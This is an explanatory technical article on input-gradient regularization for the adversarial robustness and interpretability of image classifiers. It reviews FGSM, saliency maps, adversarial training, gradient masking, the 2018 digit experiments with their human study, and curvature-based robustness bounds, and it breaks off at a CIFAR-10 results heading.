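# Input-gradient regularization for robustness and interpretability

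## Input gradients as attack direction and as explanation

Input-gradient regularization trains a neural network with an added penalty on how strongly its output, or its error, reacts to small changes in the input. It was introduced in the early 1990s to make networks more accurate on data outside their training set. Researchers have returned to it since about 2017 because the input gradient is used both to attack classifiers and to explain them. An attacker can follow the gradient to find a barely visible change that fools an image classifier, and a person can view the same gradient as a picture to try to understand why the classifier gave its answer. One penalty might therefore make networks both harder to fool and easier to understand.

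### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier takes a list of numbers and returns a score for each of several classes. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, stored as 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images, so an MNIST classifier takes 784 brightness values and returns ten scores, one per digit. The softmax formula converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The classifier picks the class with the highest probability. A neural network computes the scores from the pixels through many layers of simple arithmetic, and the adjustable numbers in those layers are called weights.

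Training a classifier means reducing a measure of its error, called the loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. Training repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, which requires the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. Backpropagation computes all these derivatives in one pass from the network's output back to its input.

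If the pass continues to the input, it also yields a derivative for each pixel, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter while everything else, including the weights, stays the same. Together, these derivatives are the input gradient. The term also covers the derivatives of a class score. For example, the score 3x₁ − 4x₂, which depends on only two pixels, has the input gradient (3, −4), because a small increase in x₁ raises the score by three times as much and a small increase in x₂ lowers it by four times as much. This score is linear, so its gradient is the same at every input, whereas a neural network is nonlinear and its input gradient differs from one image to the next.

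### One gradient, two uses

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, on purpose, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed how to make one with a single backpropagation pass. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL),

where L is the loss, ∇ₓL is its input gradient, and sign replaces each entry by +1 or −1 (an entry of exactly zero stays zero). Every pixel moves by the same small amount ε, up if brightening it raises the loss and down otherwise. The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the attacker may make. On MNIST, with brightness running from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, the attack made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People could still read the digits without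 difficulty. On full-colour photographs a budget of 0.007, about the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file, was enough to change the answer of a large network.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, had already used the gradient for a different purpose, to show which pixels matter to a class score. They took the absolute value of the score's derivative with respect to every pixel, kept the largest value across the colour channels, and displayed the result as an image called a saliency map. In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight is its importance to the score. Near any particular image, a network behaves roughly like a linear function whose weights are the input gradient, so they reasoned that the size of the gradient should measure importance there too. They tested the maps by using them to locate objects in a 2013 competition,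 with a network trained without location labels. The method got 46.4% of images wrong, against 29.9% for the winning entry, which was trained with those labels. The maps therefore carried real but crude information about position.

The attack uses the gradient of the loss and the map uses the gradient of a score, but the two are close relatives. With two classes, cross-entropy gives

∇ₓL = −(1 − p) · ∇ₓ(z_correct − z_other),

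where the z's are the two scores and p is the probability of the correct class. The loss gradient is the gradient of the gap between the scores, reversed, and multiplied by whatever probability the classifier has withheld from the correct class. That multiplier, 1 − p, causes trouble later.

### How much damage a small change can do

For a small perturbation, the loss changes by approximately the sum, over all pixels, of the gradient entry times the change in that pixel. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the best attack moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, which is FGSM. This raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, the gradient's ℓ1 norm. If the limit is instead on the perturbation's Euclidean length, the best direction is the gradient itself, and the loss rises by about ε times the gradient's ℓ2 norm. Each norm used to measure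 the perturbation has a corresponding norm for the gradient, called its dual norm. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, state the general result that, to first order, an attack of size ε raises the loss by at most ε times the dual norm of the input gradient.

In the two-pixel example, a per-pixel budget of 0.1 can shift the score by at most 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7, and a Euclidean budget of 0.1 can shift it by at most 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. With 784 pixels, each with a weight of 0.1, and the same per-pixel budget, no single pixel can move the score by more than 0.01, but together they can move it by 784 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 7.84. If the score is the gap between two classes, that is enough to reduce confidence in the right answer from 99.9% to 28%. Random noise of the same size typically shifts the score by only 0.28,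 a twenty-eighth as much, because the positive and negative changes mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this in practice when a network they trained with random noise of the same per-pixel size still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images.

In theory, larger images make classifiers easier to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues predicted that the damage would grow in proportion to the number of pixels. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this prediction to the square root of the number of pixels, because standard initialization gives a network smaller weights when it has more inputs. They proved this for a wide class of networks before training, and found experimentally that the growth persists after training but fades as regularization gets stronger.

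All of this holds only to first order. The exact bound also has a term for curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes as the input moves. How much that term matters in practice is disputed. Common networks consist of many linear pieces joined at creases, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from an image towards its FGSM version crosses more creases than a path in a random direction. It concluded that the linear explanation of adversarial examples rests on a false assumption. But Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that first-order predictions closely matched the measured damage. Both findings can be true, since a path may cross many creases where the slope hardly changes. Neither finding justifies treating a small gradient as a guarantee of robustness.

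### The penalty and its origin

If damage scales with the gradient, an obvious remedy is to train for a small gradient. The basic form of the penalized loss is

cross-entropy + λ · ‖∇ₓ cross-entropy‖₂²,

where the second term is the sum of the squared entries of the input gradient and λ sets its strength. This is a gradient-norm penalty. Minimizing it requires the derivative, with respect to the weights, of something that is already a derivative with respect to the input, so the program runs backpropagation twice: once to obtain the input gradient and once more through that calculation.

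Drucker and Le Cun called the method double backpropagation. *Improving generalization performance in character recognition* (Drucker and Le Cun, 1991) applied it to reading characters, and *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (Drucker and Le Cun, 1992) reported gains across several architectures and test sets. They wanted better generalization, not defense against attacks, and reasoned that a small change to a character should not change the answer. They also observed that the method produced smaller weights. Weight decay, an older technique, penalizes large weights directly. *Differentiating Functions of the Jacobian with Respect to the Weights* (Flake and Pearlmutter) explains that the two are not interchangeable because small weights and small derivatives are the same thing only in a linear model. A nonlinear network can have large weights with small derivatives,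 or small weights with large derivatives.

The penalty does not improve robustness if it only scales down the model's scores. Suppose that the score 3x₁ − 4x₂ is the gap between two classes and that the input is (1, 0.25), which gives a gap of 2. An attacker needs a per-pixel change of 2/7, or about 0.29, to close it. Dividing both weights by ten makes the gradient and the gap ten times smaller, so the attacker still needs 0.29. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, generalize this point with a lower bound on the size of a successful attack, which is the distance from the point of misclassification divided by the size of the gradient. The penalty helps only if it increases that ratio. The cross-entropy term counteracts uniform shrinking, because the smaller gap lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.88 to 0.55 and so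 raises the loss. The choice of λ sets the balance between the two terms.

The basic penalty uses the gradient's ℓ2 norm, but the relevant norm for the most common attack, which has a per-pixel budget, is ℓ1. For a gradient with 784 entries, the ℓ1 norm can be up to 28 times the ℓ2 norm. Finlay and Oberman therefore choose the penalty's norm to match the attack.

### Adversarial training, AutoAttack and gradient masking

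The main alternative to the gradient-norm penalty is adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the loss on clean images with the loss on their FGSM versions, and the error on attacked MNIST digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, framed adversarial training as two nested problems. The inner one is to find the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most, and the outer one is to choose the weights that minimize this worst-case loss. For the inner problem they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small FGSM steps and moves the image back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside. Their networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes,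 under the strongest attacks they tried. However, the method takes more computation, because each training step needs several extra passes through the network. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that adversarial training is also related to the gradient-norm penalty. For small ε, training on an equal mixture of clean and attacked images amounts to penalizing the dual norm of the gradient with weight ε/2, though this equivalence can fail for larger budgets.

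Researchers compare defences by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget, and by clean accuracy, the share on unaltered inputs. A weak attack makes robust accuracy look too high. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, argue that plain PGD often overstates robustness because its step size is fixed and because cross-entropy can leave it without a usable gradient. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with preset settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them with a loss that stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by a constant. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, only queries the model and uses no gradients. On more than 50 classifiers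 from 35 papers, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and it became the standard one. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that a public leaderboard listed AutoAttack results for more than 120 defence models.

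Such tests exist to catch gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attacker, so gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples lie close by. The two-pixel classifier shows how easily this happens. Multiplying both weights by ten raises the gap at (1, 0.25) to 20. Every decision stays the same, and a per-pixel change of 0.29 still flips this one, but the multiplier 1 − p drops to about two in a billion and the loss gradient nearly vanishes. If the weights are multiplied by ten again, the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero, and FGSM has no direction to follow. A penalty on the loss gradient can be lowered in the same way, without making the model more robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye and colleagues, 2018) describes other causes of masking, including operations with no usable derivative and random changes to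 the input. Masking does not stop an attacker who works from a different model. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues trained a substitute network on the answers of a commercial classifier whose workings they could not see, attacked the substitute, and found that the commercial system misclassified 84.24% of the resulting digits. Such a transferred attack, unlike a white-box attack on the model itself, needs no gradient from its target, so it is a warning sign when gradient-free or transferred attacks do better than white-box ones. Masking still occurs in recent work. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) traced part of that defence's apparent strength to random preprocessing that made the loss too jagged for gradient descent, and *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found that networks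 for reading ballots had become so confident that their gradients rounded to zero.

### What "robust" and "interpretable" can mean

*Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) considers confounds alongside small perturbations as ways that inputs can differ from the training data. A confound is a feature that predicts the label in training but not in use. Ross's example is a model of pneumonia risk that learned to rate patients with asthma as safer than others. They did fare better in the training records, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. Using the model to decide who needs intensive care would therefore endanger them. Robustness to a confound like this doesn't depend on a perturbation budget, since a patient either has asthma or does not. If x₂ in the two-pixel score is the confound, dividing both weights by ten leaves the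 classifier just as dependent on it. Reducing that dependence requires shrinking the weight on x₂ in particular, which a penalty can do if a person marks the feature as irrelevant.

"Interpretable" is an even looser term. A saliency map can be legible, meaning that people recognize something sensible in it, such as the outline of the object. It can be faithful, meaning that the pixels it highlights actually drive the output. It can also be stable, meaning that nearly identical images give nearly identical maps. A map that showed the same outline of a dog for every image would be legible and stable but would explain nothing. The raw input gradient is faithful in a narrow sense because it is the true local slope, but in ordinary networks it looks like noise. Even this faithfulness has limits. Ross notes that far from the decision boundary the gradient can be too small to be informative and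 may not match what people mean by importance.

Explanation methods that average the noise away produce cleaner pictures. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, objected that the averaging may hide background pixels that the network does react to, which would make the map misleading and leave those pixels for an attacker to exploit. They suspected that noisy gradients and vulnerability to attack came from the same fault in the network, and that it was better to fix the network rather than the picture. They therefore claimed that training a network with a penalty on its input gradients makes it more resistant to adversarial examples and makes its gradients easier to interpret as reasons for its predictions. As they put it, the claim concerns small perturbations and, mostly, legibility. The first-order bound gives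 some support for the claim about perturbations but none for the claim about legibility, because a gradient can be small and still look like noise.

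## The 2018 experiments on digit images and their human study

Ross and Doshi-Velez wrote up their experiments in 2017 and published them in February 2018 at AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference. They knew of no earlier analysis of double backpropagation as a defence against adversarial examples. In his thesis, Ross later named several groups that had studied related penalties earlier or at the same time, but noted that none had looked at interpretability. The claim that one penalty improves both robustness and interpretability starts with this work.

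### Three datasets and four networks

Ross and Doshi-Velez used three sets of small greyscale images with ten classes each: MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers from Street View, which they converted to greyscale) and notMNIST (the letters A to J in many typefaces). On each set they trained the same small convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. It had two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters of 5 by 5 pixels, followed by a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. They trained separate versions with no defence, adversarial training, defensive distillation and the gradient-norm penalty.

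For adversarial training, they mixed clean images with FGSM images at ε = 0.3, as Goodfellow and colleagues had done. They computed each perturbation from the network's predicted label to avoid label leaking. When perturbations are computed from the true label, a network can learn to infer that label from the perturbation and score higher on attacked images than on clean ones. The comparison did not include PGD training.

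Defensive distillation trains the network twice. Both rounds divide the scores by a constant called the temperature, here 50, before the softmax, which makes the probabilities less extreme. The first round uses the true labels. The second uses the first network's probabilities as labels, so a sloppily written 4 might be labeled "90% four, 8% nine". After training, the scores are no longer divided. If the correct class led by 2 with the division, it leads by 100 without it, and the multiplier 1 − p in the loss gradient falls to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which the computer in effect treats as zero. Distillation was known to stop white-box FGSM, but other researchers had already defeated it with different attacks. It is a useful example of gradient masking in this comparison.

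### Two penalties and the choice of λ

The main penalty was the squared length of the input gradient of the cross-entropy for the true label. As an alternative, Ross and Doshi-Velez replaced the true label with a uniform one that gives each of the K classes a weight of 1/K, so the penalty applies to the gradient of the negative log probability averaged over all classes. They called this penalty "certainty sensitivity" because it measures how fast the network moves towards or away from complete uncertainty as the input changes.

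With two classes, let g be the gradient of the gap between the scores and p the probability of the correct class. The gradient of the true-label loss has length (1 − p)·‖g‖, and the gradient of the uniform-label loss has length |p − ½|·‖g‖. The penalties use the squares of these lengths, which at p = 0.99 are 0.0001‖g‖² for the true-label loss and about 0.24‖g‖² for the uniform-label loss. Extra confidence alone can therefore lower the true-label penalty but not the uniform-label one.

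In practice, the true-label penalty did slightly better against FGSM, though its results sometimes depended more on λ. The uniform-label penalty occasionally made training unstable. A third variant, which used a distilled network's probabilities as the label, did no better than the true-label penalty, and a fourth, which penalized the gradient of the network's own entropy, seemed to have no effect. Ross and Doshi-Velez used the true-label penalty for the accuracy tests and the uniform-label penalty for the human study, so the robustness results come from a different network than the one people judged.

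To choose λ, they trained networks at a range of values and discarded any with less than 97% of the normal network's clean accuracy on held-out validation images. From the rest, they took the network with the highest accuracy on transferred FGSM images. This rule kept the loss of clean accuracy small, and they report that the loss was usually not significant. But the rule also tuned the penalty for transferred attacks, and the penalty later did best against those attacks. On SVHN, stronger penalties gave smaller gradients and higher accuracy under FGSM, but the networks took longer to reach normal clean accuracy. At the two strongest settings, the networks had the same accuracy on clean and attacked images, and the log probabilities of all ten classes had the same gradient, which is only possible if the probabilities do not respond to the input.

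### Transferred and white-box attacks

Ross and Doshi-Velez generated FGSM images from each of the four networks and tested all four on each batch. On images transferred from other networks, the penalized network did well on all three datasets. Adversarial training was sometimes slightly better up to ε = 0.3, the perturbation size used in that training, and the penalty was generally better above that.

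The white-box results were worse. The published paper describes the penalized networks as seemingly vulnerable to white-box attacks, but concludes that the penalty increases robustness "as much or more than adversarial training". Ross's thesis reports more precisely that under white-box FGSM, the penalized networks lost accuracy more slowly than undefended ones but faster than adversarially trained ones. It also reports that the penalty's advantage over adversarial training was slight and limited to images transferred from undefended networks.

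The distilled networks seemed to resist white-box FGSM, but on MNIST and notMNIST this was because their gradients had vanished, so the attacked images were usually identical to the originals. Adversarial images generated from any other network fooled them. Ross and Doshi-Velez also ran the targeted gradient sign method (TGSM), which lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label instead of raising the loss for the right one. The target was often the next digit up, with 0 following 9. The gradient of this loss is multiplied by one minus the probability of the wrong label. This multiplier is close to 1, so the gradient no longer vanished and distillation failed. The penalized network was as robust to TGSM as it had been to FGSM.

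Images computed on a penalized network fooled all the other networks about as well as they fooled the penalized one. Ross used this to argue that the penalty does not work by masking. If a network masks its gradients, following them doesn't change its predictions or those of any other network. A penalized network's gradients are small but informative, so an attacker who follows them far enough can produce an image that fools all the networks. Transferred attacks also did less damage than white-box ones, which supports his argument because masking typically produces the opposite. However, this evidence rules out only the crude masking seen in distillation, and a single FGSM step doesn't test how a network would hold up against an attacker who takes more steps.

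Combining the penalty with adversarial training gave the best results on SVHN, both against white-box attacks and against images transferred from ordinary networks. On MNIST, among FGSM images generated from the adversarially trained network at ε = 0.4, those that fooled that network overlapped relatively little with those that fooled the penalized network. Ross and Doshi-Velez suggested that an ensemble of differently defended networks might therefore resist transferred attacks, unless the attacker used a penalized network as the substitute. None of their networks, including the one with both defences, could withstand images generated from a penalized network.

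With the penalty, each training step took slightly more than twice as long as normal, compared with about three times as long for adversarial training. The penalty also seemed to require more steps, and some operations in the software of the time did not support the second derivatives it needs.

### The human study

Two of the attacks, repeated TGSM and the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), were hard to score by accuracy. JSMA searches for single pixels or pairs of pixels whose change raises the probability of a chosen wrong class and lowers that of the others. It continues until the network predicts the chosen class or the changes reach a preset limit. On the penalized network, many of the images these attacks produced looked like the target digit. If a person would also read an altered 0 as a 6, it is hard to count the network's answer of "6" as a mistake.

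Ross and Doshi-Velez therefore ran a pilot study with 11 people. Each person saw 30 attacked images, one of each original digit for each of three networks (undefended, distilled and penalized). The images were either MNIST digits altered by JSMA or SVHN digits altered by ten steps of TGSM, and all of them had caused their network to predict the attacker's target label. Participants did not see the original label. They wrote down the labels they thought a reasonable classifier would be most and second most likely to give, or "N/A" if no label seemed plausible. The table shows how often participants' first choice was the attacker's target, and how often the network's mistake counted as reasonable.

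| Network | MNIST: target chosen | SVHN: target chosen | MNIST: mistake reasonable | SVHN: mistake reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalized | 16.4% | 46.3% | 41.8% | 81.5% |
| Undefended | 2.0% | 40.0% | 26.0% | 63.3% |
| Distilled | 0.0% | 1.7% | 23.5% | 25.4% |

The penalized network has the highest figure in every column, but each percentage comes from few answers. Eleven people judged ten images per network, which gives 110 judgements for each. If these were split about equally between the two datasets, each percentage rests on roughly 55 answers, and 16.4% against 2.0% on MNIST means about nine answers against one. On SVHN the gap in the same measure is only about six points. For the difference in reasonable mistakes between the undefended and penalized networks, Ross and Doshi-Velez give p-values of 0.07 on MNIST and 0.08 on SVHN, neither of which meets the usual 0.05 threshold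 for statistical significance.

A mistake counted as "reasonable" if the person gave the target as either answer or marked the image as unrecognizable, so an attack that destroyed the digit would also raise this score. This could favour the penalized network, because fooling it takes bigger changes, which leave less of the original digit. The share of people who chose the target is better evidence, since random damage would rarely produce a convincing 6.

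The participants also compared full grids of altered MNIST digits from the three networks and wrote comments. All of them described clear differences between the penalized network's images and the rest. They called many of the penalized network's images "actually fairly convincing", and one person said the changes felt "more intentional". Few saw any difference between the undefended and distilled networks' images. The grids are probably the most persuasive part of the study, though they come from one small network per condition, trained for only four passes through the data. This short training made the undefended network more robust than in the main experiments.

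Even at face value, the human study measured only whether the network's errors made sense to people. No participant tried to predict the network's output from a saliency map. Ross and Doshi-Velez judged the gradients by eye, displaying the gradient of the uniform-label loss for each network. They thought the penalized networks' gradients were smoother and more intuitive, but stated that they could make no quantitative claim. As λ varied on SVHN, the networks with the most sensible-looking gradients tended to have the highest accuracy under FGSM.

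In these pictures, the gradients of adversarially trained networks were slightly more interpretable than those of undefended networks but much less interpretable than those of penalized ones. Ross and Doshi-Velez took this as a strong suggestion that adversarial training achieves robustness in a different way that does not bring interpretability, although they admitted that only a larger study with an adversarially trained network could settle the question. Later work contradicts them. For example, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018) found in *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* that the gradients of an MNIST network trained with PGD traced the strokes of the digit.

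### Results under stronger attacks

Other groups soon tested the same penalty against multi-step attacks. Roth, Nowozin and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization*, used ten steps of white-box PGD. On MNIST with a budget of 32/255, or about 0.13, the penalized network classified 90.0% of attacked images correctly, compared with 44.8% for an undefended network, 96.9% after FGSM training and 98.3% after PGD training. All four networks classified 99.4% or 99.5% of clean images correctly. The penalty therefore protected the network at this moderate budget, but less than either kind of adversarial training did.

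CIFAR-10 was harder. At 4/255, the penalized network got 46.7% of attacked images right, against 17.0% for an undefended network and 57.8% for a PGD-trained one. The penalty lowered clean accuracy from 84.0% to 80.3%. At 8/255, a network with a weaker penalty kept clean accuracy at 83.3% but scored 11.2% on attacked images, the same as an undefended network. It still scored 75.0% on attacked images transferred from an undefended network, so it would have looked robust if tested only on transferred attacks.

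Roth and colleagues also saw the unusual transfer that Ross and Doshi-Velez had reported. Their undefended CIFAR-10 network correctly classified only 27.8% of adversarial images computed on a penalized network, against 61.6% of those computed on a PGD-trained network. They thought the penalty might be producing stronger adversarial examples. But accuracy was almost the same (27.7%) on images from a network trained with ordinary weight decay, so the difference may be due more to how badly attacks on adversarially trained networks transfer than to anything special in the penalty.

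Yu and colleagues reported worse results. They used the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats small FGSM steps much as PGD does, for ten steps. On MNIST the penalized network scored 87.9% at ε = 0.1, 19.9% at 0.2 and 0.0% at 0.3, whereas the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored about 88% at 0.3. On CIFAR-10 the penalized network scored 2.6% even at 3/255. Yu and colleagues were promoting a rival penalty, so they had little reason to tune this one carefully. The CIFAR-10 figures also look doubtful. *Towards Robust Training of Neural Networks by Regularizing Adversarial Gradients* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper from the same group, gives identical accuracies for the penalized network under every attack, but a clean accuracy of 71.1% instead of 86.2%. The two papers probably report the same measurements, and at least one pairs them with the wrong clean accuracy.

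Yu and colleagues' rival penalty applies to the gradient of the gap between the correct score and the highest wrong score, before the softmax, which removes the multiplier 1 − p. They argued that the cross-entropy gradient is already very small for confident predictions, so penalizing it achieves little. Ross and Doshi-Velez had listed penalties on the raw scores as something to try. Under BIM at ε = 0.2 on MNIST, the rival penalty raised accuracy from 19.9% to 64.9% but lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) also reported better results from penalizing score gradients than from penalizing the loss gradient. It measured the average size of the smallest change that the DeepFool attack needed to fool each network. On MNIST the loss-gradient penalty did slightly better than adversarial training (0.234 against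 0.224), but a penalty on the gradients of all the class scores did much better than either, reaching 0.363 in combination with adversarial training.

The choice of norm also seems to matter. In his thesis, Ross compared ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties on a larger network for CIFAR-10. The ℓ1-penalized network tended to be more robust to white-box FGSM, as the dual-norm argument predicts for an attack that limits the change to each pixel. Adversarial examples made against it also transferred less well, so the strong transfer from the 2018 digit networks is not a general property of gradient penalties.

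An attack that does not use the network's own gradient is a further check on masking. In *Improving Gradient Regularization using Complex-Valued Neural Networks* (2021), Yeats, Chen and Li ran one that estimates the gradient from 4,000 queries per image. They tested it on 1,000 pictures of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset, with ε = 0.16. The undefended network classified none of them correctly, the penalized one 62.3% and an adversarially trained one 76.3%. This makes it unlikely that masking accounts for all of the penalty's protection, although an estimated gradient is also of little use to an attacker where the loss is almost flat.

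By 2019, Finlay and Oberman judged that the evidence for penalties of this kind was mixed and that the penalties were not competitive with multi-step adversarial training. The 2018 tests also predate AutoAttack, which *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) used to test gradient-norm training on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

The MNIST results of Yu and colleagues also suggest why the 2018 experiments looked so favourable. At ε = 0.2, their penalized network scored 60.4% under one-step FGSM but 19.9% under ten-step BIM. If the loss were linear within the budget, one FGSM step would already be the best possible attack, so nine more would not help. The 40-point difference means that the gradient changed considerably between the original image and the edge of the budget. The penalty acts only on the gradient at the training images and does not directly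 control how that gradient changes nearby.

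## Curvature, finite differences and the comparison on CIFAR-10

A small gradient at an image limits an attacker only if the gradient stays small between that image and the attacked one. In their 2019 paper, Finlay and Oberman worked out what else a network needs to be robust. They also introduced an approximation of the penalty that takes less computation and worked better than the exact one, and compared it with adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

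### Three conditions for robustness

Finlay and Oberman start from a loss whose sign shows whether the classifier is right. For an image x, ℓ(x) is the highest probability that the network gives to any wrong class minus the probability that it gives to the correct one. This loss is negative while the answer is correct, and errors begin when it reaches the threshold ℓ₀ = 0. For any perturbation v of size at most ε,

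ℓ(x + v) ≤ ℓ(x) + G · ‖v‖ + ω(ε),

where G is the dual norm of the loss's input gradient at x. The first two terms are the linear prediction. The last, ω(ε), is the largest amount by which the true loss can exceed that prediction, over all images and all perturbations up to size ε. To cause an error, a perturbation has to raise the loss to ℓ₀. No perturbation smaller than ε can do this if

(ℓ₀ − ℓ(x) − ω(ε)) / G ≥ ε.

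This inequality is easier to satisfy when the gradient and the linear approximation error are small and the gap ℓ₀ − ℓ(x) between the current loss and the loss at which errors begin is large.

The two-pixel score 3x₁ − 4x₂ shows how they interact. With the negative of the score as the loss, the gap at the input (1, 0.25) is 2, G is 7 for a per-pixel budget, and ω is zero because the score is linear. The bound gives 2/7, or 0.29, which is exactly the change an attacker needs. If the loss also curves upwards and can exceed the linear prediction by 10ε², the guaranteed distance falls to 0.22. Shrinking the gradient tenfold without changing the gap would raise the guarantee from 0.29 to 2.9 for the linear loss, but only from 0.22 to 0.41 with this curvature. Even a gradient of zero would give only 0.45.

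Distillation shows how a network can fail the first condition. If the network divides its scores by a high temperature when it makes predictions, its gradients shrink, but the probabilities of all N classes also move towards 1/N, which closes the gap. The gap and the gradient shrink at the same rate, so their ratio settles at a constant value, again 0.29 for the two-pixel classifier, and the network becomes neither harder nor easier to attack. Finlay and Oberman write that the guaranteed distance approaches zero in this case, which is too strong.

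The distilled networks that Ross and Doshi-Velez tested had the opposite problem. Their probabilities were almost exactly 0 or 1, which made the gap as wide as it could be, but the probabilities had to swap within a thin strip around the decision boundary. The loss jumps from about −1 to about 1 in that strip, and the linear prediction doesn't capture this jump, so ω exceeds the gap. Milder forms of this failure are common in piecewise-linear networks, where the loss can rise steeply a short distance from an image at which the gradient is small.

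Nobody can compute ω exactly for a network of realistic size. Finlay and Oberman estimated it by sampling many perturbed images and fitting a statistical distribution to the largest errors, so their bound is heuristic rather than proven.

### From adversarial training to a gradient penalty

The same inequality connects the penalty to adversarial training, whose inner problem is to find

max over v of [ℓ(x + v) − c(v)],

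where ℓ now stands for the training loss and c(v) is a cost that limits the attacker. PGD training uses a hard budget, in which the cost is zero up to size δ and infinite beyond it. Finlay and Oberman object that this fixes one scale, so a network can be safe at size δ and vulnerable just above it. They use the quadratic cost ‖v‖²/(2δ) instead, which allows perturbations of any size but charges more for larger ones.

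Suppose that the curvature of the loss is at most C, so that the loss exceeds its linear prediction by at most ½C‖v‖². Writing r for the size of the perturbation, the inner maximum is at most

ℓ(x) + max over r of [rG + ½Cr² − r²/(2δ)].

If δC is less than 1, the expression in brackets is a parabola that opens downwards. It peaks at r = δG/(1 − δC), where its value is ½G² · δ/(1 − δC). The adversarial training loss is therefore at most

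ℓ(x) + (λ/2) · G², with λ = δ/(1 − δC),

which is the ordinary loss plus a squared gradient-norm penalty. For a loss without curvature, λ is simply δ. At δC = 0.5 the penalty has to be twice as strong, and at δC = 0.9 ten times. Once δC reaches 1, no penalty of this form is enough, because the attacker gains more from the curvature than a larger perturbation costs.

With a hard budget, the maximum lies at the edge of the budget and equals δG + ½Cδ². If the curvature is negligible, the penalty becomes δ times the unsquared dual norm.

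The constants in the paper are not quite consistent. Finlay and Oberman give the remainder as C‖v‖², without the ½, which would make λ equal to δ/(1 − 2δC). For the hard budget they print a weight of 1/δ, which would make the penalty stronger for weaker attacks. A weight of δ follows from the derivation and agrees with the first-order result of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues.

The derivation also assumes that the loss has second derivatives everywhere, whereas the experiments used piecewise-linear networks. More importantly, it treats C as fixed. Finlay and Oberman tune λ instead of computing C, but training changes the network's curvature, and the exact penalty has no term that keeps it low.

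### The finite-difference method

Finlay and Oberman's second change was to replace the gradient's length with the rise in the loss over a short step, because double backpropagation is slow on large networks. For each batch of images, their algorithm works as follows.

1. Compute the loss ℓ(x) and its input gradient g by ordinary backpropagation.
2. Scale the gradient to length one, d = g/‖g‖₂. For per-pixel attacks, use d = sign(g)/√N, where N is the number of input values. If g is zero, set d to zero.
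3. Treat d as a constant from here on, so that the program never differentiates the gradient.
4. Move the image a distance h in this direction, to z = x + hd, and compute ℓ(z).
5. Add λ · ((ℓ(z) − ℓ(x))/h)² to the loss and update the weights with a second ordinary backpropagation.

This was about 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks sized for MNIST and about 50% faster on those for CIFAR-10.

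In the per-pixel version, the quotient in step 5 approximates the gradient's ℓ1 norm divided by √N, so the penalty approximates the squared ℓ1 norm divided by N. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, N is 3,072. The λ in this version is therefore on a different scale from the λ in the derivation. The point z is an FGSM image with a budget of h/√N per pixel. The method is closer to adversarial training than it looks, because it penalizes the increase in loss from one very small FGSM step.

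The method discourages curvature because its approximation is imperfect. If the slope of the loss along d increases at rate κ, the quotient is about ‖g‖₂ + ½hκ instead of ‖g‖₂. For a gradient of length 1, a curvature of 20 and a step of 0.1, the quotient is 2 and the penalty is 4, while the exact penalty would be 1. Training can then lower the penalty by flattening the loss as well as by shrinking the gradient. However, the effect covers only a short distance. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 255 levels, a step of 0.1 moves each pixel by about half a level, whereas the usual test on CIFAR-10 allows changes of up to eight levels.

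### Results on CIFAR-10

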